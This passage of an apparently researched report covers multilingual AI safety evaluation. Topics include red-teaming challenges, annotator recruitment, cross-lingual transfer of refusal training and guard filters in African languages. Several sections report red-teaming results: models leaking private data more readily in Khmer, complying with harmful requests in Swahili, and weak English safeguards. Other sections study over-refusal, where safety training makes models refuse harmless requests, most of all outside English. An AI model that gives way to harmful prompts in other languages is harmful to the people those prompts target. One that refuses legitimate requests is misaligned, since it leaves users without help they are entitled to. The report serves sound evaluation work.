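Singapore had already tried a different approach in late 2024, when its digital development agency, IMDA, brought together 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for biased responses. Another 308 people took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how they tested four models in English and in regional languages from Hindi to Vietnamese. Participants wrote their own prompts, as ordinary users might, after agreeing on the main concerns in each country. India added caste to the list and South Korea added physical appearance, both of which a translated American test could easily have missed.

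| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Responses flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted by annotators | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |

Annotators rejected four in ten of the responses that local experts flagged, so even motivated experts' flags need a second reader. IMDA called human red-teaming and annotation "very resource-intensive" and began looking for ways to automate them.

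The challenge was more useful for finding local problems than for measuring them. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts in the in-person event, but attack success rates can't be calculated because the total number of attempts in each language is missing. Participants may also have been more inventive in their own language. A single message was enough for 86.1% of the successes, but this figure means little because the scoring was designed to encourage short attempts.

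IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) covers a second round, in which over 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether apps leak private data. The round added countries including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. One participant needed more than an hour to extract data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. This result comes from one person and one app, and the participant would have had a head start in Khmer if they had already worked through the English version.

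AILuminate, which supplied most of the joint test's prompts, shows how slowly a polished benchmark expands to new languages. In February 2025 it was available in English and French, and MLCommons promised Chinese and Hindi by the end of that year. In June 2026 the AILuminate website still listed both as in development, though another MLCommons page mentions a limited Chinese version. The delay came even though the consortium has more than 125 members and both languages are widely spoken.

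MLCommons' newer work looks more promising for testing local harms. It is developing over 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, written for each culture and checked by native speakers, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. In *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), MLCommons said it planned a first release to researchers that summer. The languages named are all Asian, so Hausa or Yoruba speakers would gain little directly.

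### Whether the multilingual work continued

In July 2025, the network ran another multilingual test, this time of agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The languages were the same except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud.

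Drawing on lessons from the earlier exercise, the institutes used two judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions, and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. They also recorded whether each response was comprehensible and in the right language.

Disagreement between judges and people was much higher:

| | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 15% | 36% |
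| Smaller judge, which officially supports only English | 23% | 41% |

Agents are harder to grade than chat responses, because a judge has to follow a series of actions. Hiding the judge's verdicts may also have raised the rates, if annotators had been deferring to the judge in the earlier test. The two tests used different models and tasks, so one can't separate these effects.

The worst languages were now Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which fits the data explanation better than the earlier ranking did. Kiswahili had gone from one of the lowest rates to one of the highest. At a minimum, a judge that seems reliable for chat in a language needs checking again before anyone uses it on agents.

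The safety gap between languages was less clear. Agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, but English had an advantage with only one of the two models. With 156 tasks and a single run, small differences are weak evidence of a real gap. Agents also often failed for technical reasons, including on about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test after that one. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, has refocused on the science behind evaluation. Shared methods could help later multilingual tests, but they don't show how this year's models behave in Telugu.

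In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a newer study from Meta, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in ten languages besides English. They adapted the automatic grader to each language and calibrated it against human judgements, much as the joint testing teams had recommended. Every agent did worse outside English. The share of tasks completed at least once in three tries fell by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models did not close the gap. The study tested only whether agents could do ordinary tasks, not whether they would refuse harmful ones.

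## Finding annotators: the Aya and Amplify projects

The joint government test had a single annotator for Telugu, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. Two data projects looked for native speakers on a larger scale. Aya, run by Cohere's research lab, relied mostly on volunteers and accepted anyone fluent in a language. Amplify, run by Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda, recruited professionals such as nurses, teachers and lawyers.

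Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, cite the low-resource double bind as one reason speakers of many languages can't improve the technology themselves. Kreutzer and Hooker, who helped coin the term, also worked on Aya. The project addressed the data half of the problem. Over eight months, its contributors wrote or edited 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages for training chat models to follow instructions. The pairs are everyday material rather than a safety test, but a safety project would have to recruit many of the same people.

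### How Aya found its volunteers

Six regional leads recruited 84 "language ambassadors", native speakers who brought in volunteers, ran online work sessions and looked for problems in the data. New volunteers could attend a weekly introduction, which ended with everyone submitting a few examples live. In all, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered.

Small design decisions affected who could take part. At first, volunteers could log in only through Discord, a chat service that is inaccessible or little used in some countries. When the team added Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 46% of users came through mobile browsers, so the site had to work on a phone, though some of them may also have had a computer. For these volunteers, the mobile data prices that Ahia and colleagues charted were a direct cost of taking part.

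Better software could not solve every problem. Power outages and unstable connections cut meetings short. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly, then withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. The project's Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict. Volunteers earned certificates and project clothing after 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. But the organisers could not ship gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

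More than two-thirds of the people who registered were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men, so they were not a representative sample of speakers. The average annotator contributed on five days, so the organisers had to keep recruiting.

### How the volunteers checked each other

One volunteer wrote a prompt and answer, another could edit them, and another could rate the edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). Halfway through the project, the organisers began using these reviews to rank people on a public leaderboard:

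score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

Here E is the number of examples a person edited, Q is the average rating of that person's edits, and C is the number of examples the person wrote from scratch. T is how many of those original examples other people reviewed, and T₊ is how many got a positive review. Someone with 100 edits rated 4.2 on average and 200 original examples, 80% of them well received, would score 1.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 280. A rating of 3 means the edit made no noticeable difference, so anyone averaging 3 or less got no credit for editing.

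After the score appeared, people contributed more and wrote longer answers, though it is less clear that the answers were better. The guidelines encouraged full sentences, and reviewers approved longer examples somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.27), so the score may have partly rewarded length.

Peer review also requires more than one contributor in each language. One contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the format, pasting part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer. In a language with many reviewers, someone would probably notice the mistake early. In Zulu and Sindhi, one volunteer did all the writing and editing, so no second speaker corrected the examples.

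Most languages had more annotators than that, but many had only a few more. The median language had 15 annotators, and in 12 languages, five people or fewer contributed every example. The mean was 24.75 annotators per language, or about 1,600 across 65 languages. That total counts someone who worked in two languages twice, so at most about 1,600 of the 2,997 registered users contributed to the published dataset.

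A language's resources did not determine the turnout, though. Malagasy, a low-resource language, had the most examples of any language (14,597), and its contributions were among the most evenly spread. English had about 4,200 and Kurdish only 79. Singh and colleagues don't know why some groups stayed motivated, but the Malagasy result suggests that annotators are sometimes scarce because there are too few people to organise them.

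### Paid writers for harmful prompts

Cohere did not rely on volunteers for its safety data. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers for all 7,419 prompts of the Aya red-teaming set, which later served to test and train models. The writers also recorded the dialect and could not use Google Translate for their English versions. The share of harms that they marked as local rather than global varied widely:

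| Language | Prompts | Marked as local harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |

One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. A reader has to know that this indigenous group has been left out of the school system to see the prompt's full harm. An outsider translating an English test set would be unlikely to write it.

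The percentages are less reliable than they look. According to the instructions given to annotators, many earlier submissions had answered the global-or-local question wrongly. The instructions also counted quite different things as local. "Little monkey" is local because it is an affectionate name for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian, while a question about consuming marijuana is local because many countries allow it. The gap between Arabic and Filipino may partly reflect how annotators understood the question.

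None of the eight languages in Cohere's set of harmful examples is low-resource. Singh and colleagues group languages by Joshi and colleagues' classes and rate seven of the eight as high-resource and Filipino as mid-resource. By the same grouping, 31 of the 65 languages in the volunteers' dataset of everyday examples are low-resource.

Cohere probably chose its languages because it already had paid annotators for most of them. It had hired people to correct machine translations in Arabic, Hindi, Spanish, French, Serbian and Russian for a separate test of ordinary ability. The red-teaming set covers the same six languages, plus English and Filipino. If so, the languages with the least safety data were also the ones for which a company would have had to hire a new team of annotators.

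Aakanksha and colleagues' results also show why automated grading can't easily replace these people. They asked native speakers and GPT-4 to judge whether models' responses were harmful, in the six languages used for training:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| After the best-balanced training method | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

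They describe the agreement as high, but people found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. The figures imply a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4, well below the Nigerian team's minimum of 0.60. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better as judges. Still, these languages are far better resourced than Yoruba or Luganda.

### Recruiting professionals in five African countries

Amplify focused on harm instead of everyday language. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid et al., 2025) describes a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda that collected 8,091 adversarial queries. Local researchers first chose sensitive subjects such as health, finance and law, then recruited people who worked in them. These people were expected to know the risks in their field, as a midwife, for example, knows which dangerous beliefs people hold about childbirth.

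Experienced professionals were too busy. The team instead recruited younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years' experience, and the quality of the queries dropped slightly. Women made up 54% of the final contributors, a far higher share than in Aya.

Each expert had to complete training, in a workshop or through an Android app, before they could submit queries in the app. Pre-recorded videos were not always enough, and some participants struggled with ideas such as implicit bias. During sprints of two to four weeks, the experts wrote queries and labelled each with a topic, a kind of harm and the social group it concerned. The app warned them about near-duplicates. Afterwards, team members who knew the language and region checked whether each query was coherent, different from the author's other queries, rooted in local beliefs and correctly labelled. They used AI tools to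 help, but the lack of digital dictionaries and other software made checking hard in Luganda and Igbo.

The queries reflect local knowledge. One in Chichewa repeats a belief that greeting a person with albinism drives people mad. Others concern widow inheritance in Malawi or brushing one's teeth with charcoal in Uganda to prevent disease. Rashid and colleagues describe the queries as highly likely to produce unsafe responses, but they report no tests on models. Many read like ordinary questions, such as whether only women get depressed, and a good model should answer those rather than refuse. A team using the set would therefore have to judge how good the answers are, which takes longer than counting refusals.

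Most of the data is also in English:

| Country | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1,011 | 872 Akan |
| Kenya | 1,162 | 98 Swahili |
| Malawi | 735 | 578 Chichewa |
| Nigeria | 1,132 | 338 Igbo, 336 Nigerian Pidgin |
| Uganda | 1,263 | 566 Luganda |
| **Total** | **5,303** | **2,788** |

English queries with Kenyan or Ghanaian content are useful, since many people there use chatbots in English. But they can't be used to test how a model behaves in Swahili, which has only 98 queries despite being one of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Recruiting by profession may have contributed to the low number, because people who studied and work in English may find it easier to write about medicine or law in English. Many participants also said they would be more comfortable speaking than writing, which suggests that a written test misses some of what they know.

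### What a contribution costs

Neither project published a total budget, but the figures allow some comparisons:

| | Aya's volunteer dataset | Amplify |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 2,997 registered | 259 trained |
| People who contributed | About 1,600 at most | 155 |
| Examples or queries | 204,114 | 8,091 |
| Per person who joined | 68 | 31 |
| Per contributor | At least 127 | 52 |
| Reward | Certificates, clothing, public credit | Payment or certificates, named as "data authors" |

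These yields don't measure efficiency, because an Aya example could be a short factual question, while Amplify queries averaged about 60 words and each had to contain a plausible local harm. Amplify's contributors wrote about 3,200 words each.

Recruiting and training took up more of Amplify's effort than you would guess from the number of queries. The team trained 1.67 people for every one who became a contributor. If we guess that training took one day per person, each day of training yielded 31 queries, only 11 of them in an African language. This recruiting and training effort is the term R in the formula for a safety test.

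Rashid and colleagues don't report how much they paid or how many hours people worked. They note that setting a fair rate across countries is difficult and that legal requirements in Brazil may rule out paying experts directly. Singh and colleagues report that the people who corrected machine translations earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour (about US$22 at the time), Cohere's standard rate for highly complex tasks.

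At that rate, if each of the 138,844 examples that the volunteers wrote from scratch took five minutes, the writing alone would have cost about 347,000 Canadian dollars, without any editing or review. A small safety test would cost much less. The 108 hours of work to score the Nigerian team's whole sample would have cost about 3,240 Canadian dollars. An unfunded group in Yaoundé or Kano may not be able to afford that, but it is a very small sum for a company that sells access to its model in those places.

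### The annotation scarcity paradox

Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that a shortage of people qualified to judge model output is becoming the main limit on the field. Researchers can extend models to new languages faster than they can find these people. The shortage was less obvious with older systems, because software could score a translation or a topic label against a known answer. Judging whether an open-ended answer is safe and culturally appropriate takes someone who knows the language and culture deeply. Marivate calls the mismatch the "annotation scarcity paradox" and considers it structural because it comes from how the field distributes money, credit and control, so better logistics alone won't fix it.

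Marivate illustrates how little of Africa the field has reached with these counts:

| | African languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 2,144 | 100% |
| With any speech recognition | At least 150 | 7% |
| In a major benchmark (AfroBench) | 64 | 3% |
| In a regional language model | 20 | 1% |

The table mainly shows that most African languages have neither models nor tests. Its figures are well sourced, but they don't show the paradox. If models were developing faster than the ability to test them, one would expect models to cover more languages than benchmarks do, but the benchmark covers three times as many languages as the regional model. The paradox could still be real, because large commercial models handle many more languages to some degree, and speech recognition covers more languages than AfroBench.

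The 3% figure also counts every language equally, whether it has 500 speakers or 50 million, so the share of people covered is probably much higher. The share of languages covered is similar outside Africa. By Marivate's figures, the main collections or benchmarks cover 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages in Southeast Asia, 29 of about 800 in South Asia and fewer than 25 of over 1,000 in the Americas, or around 3% in each region.

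Marivate's paper is a narrative review, which means that it interprets a selection of earlier work and adds no new data. Marivate is open about this, and about having long worked in African language technology. The evidence for the various parts of the argument differs a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Few African languages have tests or models | Counts of published systems and datasets |
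| Some languages have only a handful of annotators | Aya's records, which count the volunteers who joined rather than the people who could do the work |
| Models are growing faster than the supply of qualified judges | Marivate's reading of the literature, with no count of annotators over time |
| Companies underpay African data workers | Earlier research that Marivate cites, with no new wage figures |
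| Slower, community-run projects produce better data in the long run | Mostly practitioner experience |

The experience of people who run these projects deserves some weight, since they see volunteers drop out and planned meetings never happen. But the central claim, about the supply of judges, should be measurable. A project could advertise the same annotation work in one language at several rates of pay and record how many qualified people apply. If applications rise quickly with pay, the scarcity is mostly a lack of money; otherwise, the limit is training or the number of speakers.

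The limited evidence suggests that the main obstacles to finding annotators for the larger languages are money and organisation, since Akinode and colleagues could hire Yoruba speakers on a freelance site. Cherokee is a much better example of a language whose speakers are scarce.

### Who gets paid and who owns the data

Marivate's argument about labour draws on research by Okolo, who documented how companies rely on poorly paid workers in Africa and elsewhere to filter harmful text and rate models' answers. As a rough comparison, the freelancers who corrected prompts for *TukaBench* earned $0.50 for four to six minutes' work, or $5 to $7.50 an hour. Cohere's translation editors earned three to four times as much for similar work.

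That difference doesn't prove exploitation. A few dollars an hour can be a good wage in one country and a poor one in another, and *TukaBench* is an academic project rather than a company. But low rates also affect the data. People with better options will leave, and these usually include the most valuable annotators, who know both the language and a field such as medicine. Amplify had trouble attracting experienced professionals even with Google's backing.

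Ownership is a separate issue from pay. Cohere released the Aya data under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use it for free, including to build a commercial product. The volunteers mostly wanted their languages to be included, and a free licence helps with that, since a student in Antananarivo can download the Malagasy data as easily as a company can. But Cohere keeps more control over the text its own commercial model writes. Its terms don't allow people to use that text to train other models, so Aakanksha and colleagues needed a special exception to train on it.

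Marivate wants communities to keep ownership of their language data and decide how others may use it. Several licences and sets of principles now share this goal, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License and the CARE Principles for Indigenous data.

One difficulty is that someone has to speak for the community, and speakers of the same language disagree. Aya's contributors argued with the coordinators even about what counted as a separate language and what was a dialect. Restrictions can also slow down other small teams, which can't reuse someone else's prompts and guidelines as quickly if they have to negotiate a licence first.

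The case for controlled access is stronger, though, for harmful prompts than for recipes or poems. The Amplify team worries that malicious users could misuse its data, and is looking for ways to share it that still help researchers in poorer countries.

### Reading harmful material in a small group

Annotators for safety tests have to read, and sometimes write, abuse, threats and descriptions of violence. The categories in the Aya red-teaming set include self-harm and sexual exploitation. Marivate cites the psychological toll of such work but doesn't measure it. Rashid and colleagues discuss privacy and misuse but don't report how the work affected their contributors. There seems to be little evidence on whether the toll is worse in small groups, but there are good reasons to expect that it is.

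The most obvious effect of having few annotators is that each has more to read. Suppose a test produces 1,200 responses and two people have to read each one. Twenty annotators could split the work and read 120 each, but if there are only two, both have to read all 1,200, and they will probably get the next model's responses as well.

A large group can also let people skip subjects they find distressing. If one of two annotators skips self-harm, only one person reads those responses, so the team can't calculate agreement on them. If either annotator leaves the project, the test stops. Much of the hate speech in a small language will also concern groups the annotators belong to or live beside.

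Writing the prompts also carries risks. During Amplify's early work in Uganda, some participants worried about repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. Experts with such worries may avoid the subject, which would make the test least useful for the people most at risk. The problem is worse in a small group, where it is easier to guess who wrote each prompt.

Teams can reduce the load on annotators by scoring only a sample of the responses, as the Nigerian researchers did. An automated judge could also score some of the worst material. In Japan's part of the joint government test, the judge flagged nearly half of the harmful responses and no harmless ones, so people there could have skipped the flagged responses without losing accuracy. A team working in Hausa would first have to check that its judge is equally reliable, which would require its annotators to read a good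 deal of harmful text.

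## Methods that need less native-language data

A team with few annotators can try using machines to write or translate training examples, relying on English safety training to carry over to Hausa, or reserving human labels for the most informative responses. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from languages with far more data than Hausa.

### Teaching refusals with machine-made examples

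Cohere taught its Aya model to refuse harmful requests in 101 languages through safety context distillation. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) first tried adding an instruction to each prompt to check whether the request was harmful and, if so, to explain that the model does not engage with such requests. With the instruction machine-translated into the language of the prompt, the model refused 88% of harmful requests on average, with a low of 72% in Scottish Gaelic.

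A permanent instruction has drawbacks, though. It can make a model refuse harmless requests, and in some open-ended writing tasks this one made toxic text more likely. Distillation aims to keep the refusals and drop the instruction:

1. Take harmful prompts from published test sets and machine-translate them into the other languages.
2. Give each prompt and the instruction to a "teacher" model, and save its response.
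3. Pair the saved response with the original prompt, without the instruction.
4. Train the "student" model on these pairs along with its ordinary examples.

The teacher was an early version of Aya, and nobody had to write refusals by hand. The safety pairs had a weight of 3% in the student's training data. Each language had 1,360 training prompts, so at the $0.50 per prompt paid for *TukaBench*, human translation into 100 languages would have cost $68,000.

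Human raters then judged responses to 120 held-back prompts per language in English, Arabic and Hindi. Distillation cut the share of harmful responses from 89–90% to 4–11%. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) gives the reduction as 78–89%, which looks more like a difference in percentage points than a relative reduction, which would be roughly 88–96%. GPT-4 rated no more than 13% of responses harmful after distillation in any of 11 languages, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic.

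Ordinary performance declined slightly, with scores on general tasks falling by 0.2 to 3.2 points. On everyday prompts, people preferred the original model's response 36% of the time and the safer model's 28% of the time, and called the rest ties. They found the refusals repetitive and overly apologetic.

The test was fairly easy because its prompts came from one of the two collections that supplied the training prompts. It shows that the model learned to refuse familiar kinds of request. When the Nigerian team tested Aya 101 on prompts of the team's own, the model refused only 5% of them in English. Either the team used a version without the safety training, or the refusals did not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

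Distillation also needs a teacher that can already write a sensible refusal in the target language. Üstün and colleagues suspect that Aya learned to do this from text generated by Command, an earlier Cohere model, because Aya's refusals often included a statement that Cohere had trained it.

### Merging separately trained models

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. The simplest version is a weighted average:

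θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where the α's add up to 1

An equal merge averages the weights of two models, so a weight that is 0.2 in a model trained for safety and 0.6 in one trained for general tasks becomes 0.4. SLERP blends two models along a curve instead of a straight line. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts where training pushed the same weight in opposite directions. All three methods need far less computing than another round of training.

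Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging with the usual approach of training one model on a mixture of safety and general examples. They started from an Aya model with 8 billion parameters and worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Most of the training data was synthetic or translated. GPT-4 judged the results, and these are the scores after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses:

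| Method | Reduction in harmful responses | Share of ordinary prompts where GPT-4 preferred the new model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| One model, safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merged with SLERP | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merged with TIES | 65.1% | 63.6% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models works better than mixing data, because SLERP did better than the 15% mixture on both measures. But the 15% mixture was a weak point of comparison, since the model trained on safety data alone also did better on both measures, and it reduced harm more than any of the merges. When the models instead learned by imitating example responses, only one of the four merging methods reduced harm more than the mixture.

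A second experiment is more relevant to small language communities. The researchers trained a separate model for each language and merged them. Merging reduced harmful responses by up to 6.6% and improved general performance by up to 3.8%, compared with training one model on all the languages together. In principle, a group in Kano could train a Hausa model and merge it with another group's Yoruba model without either group sharing its data. Both groups would have to start from the same base model, and each would still need the data and processors to train its own model. The experiment included no language as poorly resourced as Hausa, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for such languages.

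### Does English safety training carry over?

The approach that needs the least native-language data is to do no safety training in the language and rely on cross-lingual transfer. Four studies from 2026 examine how well this works, and their results conflict partly because they measure different things.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as they read prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result is a direction, r(English), which earlier research had linked to refusing. They did the same in each African language and calculated how much of the English signal remained:

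retained signal = (r(English) · r(language)) / (r(English) · r(English)) × 100%

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If r(English) is (4, 0) and r(Hausa) is (1, 3), the retained signal is 4/16, or 25%. Harmful Hausa prompts would then push the model only a quarter as far towards refusal as harmful English ones. The actual figures for translated prompts were mostly much lower:

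| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

A low figure could mean that the model recognises the harm but doesn't connect it to refusing, or that it doesn't understand the prompt. Oppong and colleagues favour the first explanation, noting that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts produced almost identical directions. That is weak evidence of understanding, because the paired prompts ask for much the same thing and both calculations subtract the same average. A fluent Swahili response in which Mistral complied with a harmful request is better evidence. In Amharic, however, the models often produced garbled text, which suggests poor comprehension. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements are correlations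 and don't prove what causes the failures.

Results for larger commercial models are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and repeated every prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

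OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect if English training transfers poorly. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since only 2.2% of Grok's responses suggested it.

The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal was. It includes all 16 Grok configurations, and the 22 probably come from only six or seven distinct models. Four others are DeepSeek configurations that failed on about 3% of prompts overall, so it matters little which language did worst. Still, the Grok result shows that a gap between languages can come from weak English safeguards as well as from poor transfer.

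### What transfer costs in usefulness

Safety training can also carry over too crudely and make a model less helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been largely disabled. They used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful response in each pair:

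safety cost = share of prompts where the judge preferred the copy without refusals

extra cost = safety cost in the language − safety cost in English

For Gemma 3, the safety cost was 17.5% in English and about 37% in the other languages. The table gives the extra cost for all four models, in percentage points, averaged over the five languages. It also shows how often each intact model responded unsafely to a separate set of harmful prompts.

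| Model | Extra cost | Extra cost, responses of similar length | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | 5.4% | 3.5–8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | 6.7% | 3.2–9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | 7.9% | 8.9–16.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | 6.7% | 3.5–10.2% |

Yoon and colleagues write that people using other languages "consistently" pay more, but this is clearly true of only two of the four models. They also argue that users of many languages get both weaker protection and less helpful responses. In Gemma, this is true of four of the five languages, but the difference in protection is three to seven prompts out of 315.

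The loss of helpfulness in Gemma and Qwen2.5 is better established. Their responses often became thinner and less practical, which a count of refusals would not show. On prompts with no hint of danger, the extra loss fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it seems to come from safety training.

Qwen3 had a lower cost outside English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to its safeguards failing to engage. But that can't fully explain the difference, because an average of about 7% of its responses in the other languages were unsafe, barely more than in English.

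The most direct test of transfer was a smaller experiment with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy was trained on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on ordinary examples instead. The judge preferred the copy without safety training on 57.9% of English prompts, but on only 41.6% of prompts in four other languages. The English safety examples changed the model's behaviour most in English, which is consistent with weak transfer.

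None of the five languages faces the double bind of limited data and limited compute. A developer could pass a test of harmful prompts in Korean and still give Korean speakers a worse product. Nobody has measured whether the same happens in Hausa.

### Filters in ten African languages

Some developers put a separate filter between the chat model and its user. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such filters, and general-purpose models doing the same job, work in ten African languages. It also shows how much a team can do with a small amount of expert writing.

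The test began with English queries written by nurses, lawyers and other professionals in the Amplify project. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in the relevant country. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and another that broke them. Google Translate then translated everything into African languages. The test draws on African expertise, but none of its text was originally written in an African language.

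Translation quality varied widely by language. An automatic check cut the test set from 3,572 pairs of rules and conversations to 2,307. All 435 Swahili pairs passed, compared with 98 of 388 in Igbo and 144 of 317 in Yoruba. The team dropped Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi. They set the cutoff by having one native speaker in each of four languages read 20 examples, then applied the same cutoff to the languages that nobody had checked.

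The scores below are F1, where higher is better:

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
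| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Even the best models lost between 11 and 18 points when the conversation was not in English. Some of that loss is probably due to the translations, since an 11% drop in F1 could reflect muddled text as well as a weak filter, and the test can't separate the two. Of the 15 models, 11 did better with the rules left in English, so a small team may not need to translate its safety policy, as long as it tries both versions with its chosen model. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard show that a larger model is not always a safer choice.

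### Choosing what people label

Many test prompts reveal very little. If every model refuses a prompt, having a Hausa speaker read another refusal adds almost nothing. Item response theory, which researchers developed for school and psychological tests, offers a way to find the informative prompts. Its common two-parameter form is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models.

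Take two models, with θ = 0 and θ = 2, and two prompts, both with a = 2. On a prompt of difficulty 1, the models respond safely 12% and 88% of the time, so a few responses will usually tell them apart. On a prompt of difficulty −3, both respond safely more than 99% of the time. The usual measure of what one response reveals is

information = a² × P(safe) × (1 − P(safe))

For a model halfway between the two, with θ = 1, this is 1 for the harder prompt and about 0.0013 for the easier one, so one response to the harder prompt is worth roughly 750 responses to the easier one.

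Zhang and colleagues extended the formula to several languages by splitting difficulty into parts:

difficulty in a language = b + γ + τ

γ measures how much harder a language is overall, and τ measures how much harder a particular prompt is in that language than expected. The analysis also lets each model's safety vary by language. A large τ can be a sign of a bad translation. Of the cases that native speakers rated, the 50 most extreme included six serious mistranslations, where chance would predict about two. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. A team whose only translator has little time could have them check the prompts with the largest τ first.

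All of this requires an initial pool of labels, because a prompt's difficulty can be measured only after several models have answered it and their responses have been graded. Marivate notes that the most poorly resourced languages may not have enough labels to start with. Zhang and colleagues got their labels from GPT-5.2, and human graders checked only 300 responses. In a language where automated judges are unreliable, relying on one could introduce errors into the difficulty scores.

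As a rough estimate of when the pool saves time overall, suppose two people grade ten models' responses to 400 prompts, answering one question about each response. At half a minute per judgement, that takes about 67 hours. If the results let the team test each later model with 50 well-chosen prompts, grading takes 50 minutes per model instead of nearly seven hours. The time saved exceeds the initial 67 hours after about 12 more models, or sooner if the team wanted results for the first ten anyway. New models come out often enough to make that plausible, but as they improve, some of the chosen prompts will become too easy.

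Labels from other languages may reduce the size of the pool. When Zhang and colleagues predicted each language's results from the other nine, their accuracy score was 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A team could use difficulty scores from English and Swahili to choose its first Hausa prompts. This is likely to work less well for the lowest-resource languages, where it would help most, because they had the largest shares of prompts that were unusually hard for the language, at 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven.

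Active learning applies a similar idea one batch at a time:

1. People label a small random set of responses.
2. The team trains a classifier on those labels and uses it to estimate how likely each remaining response is to be harmful.
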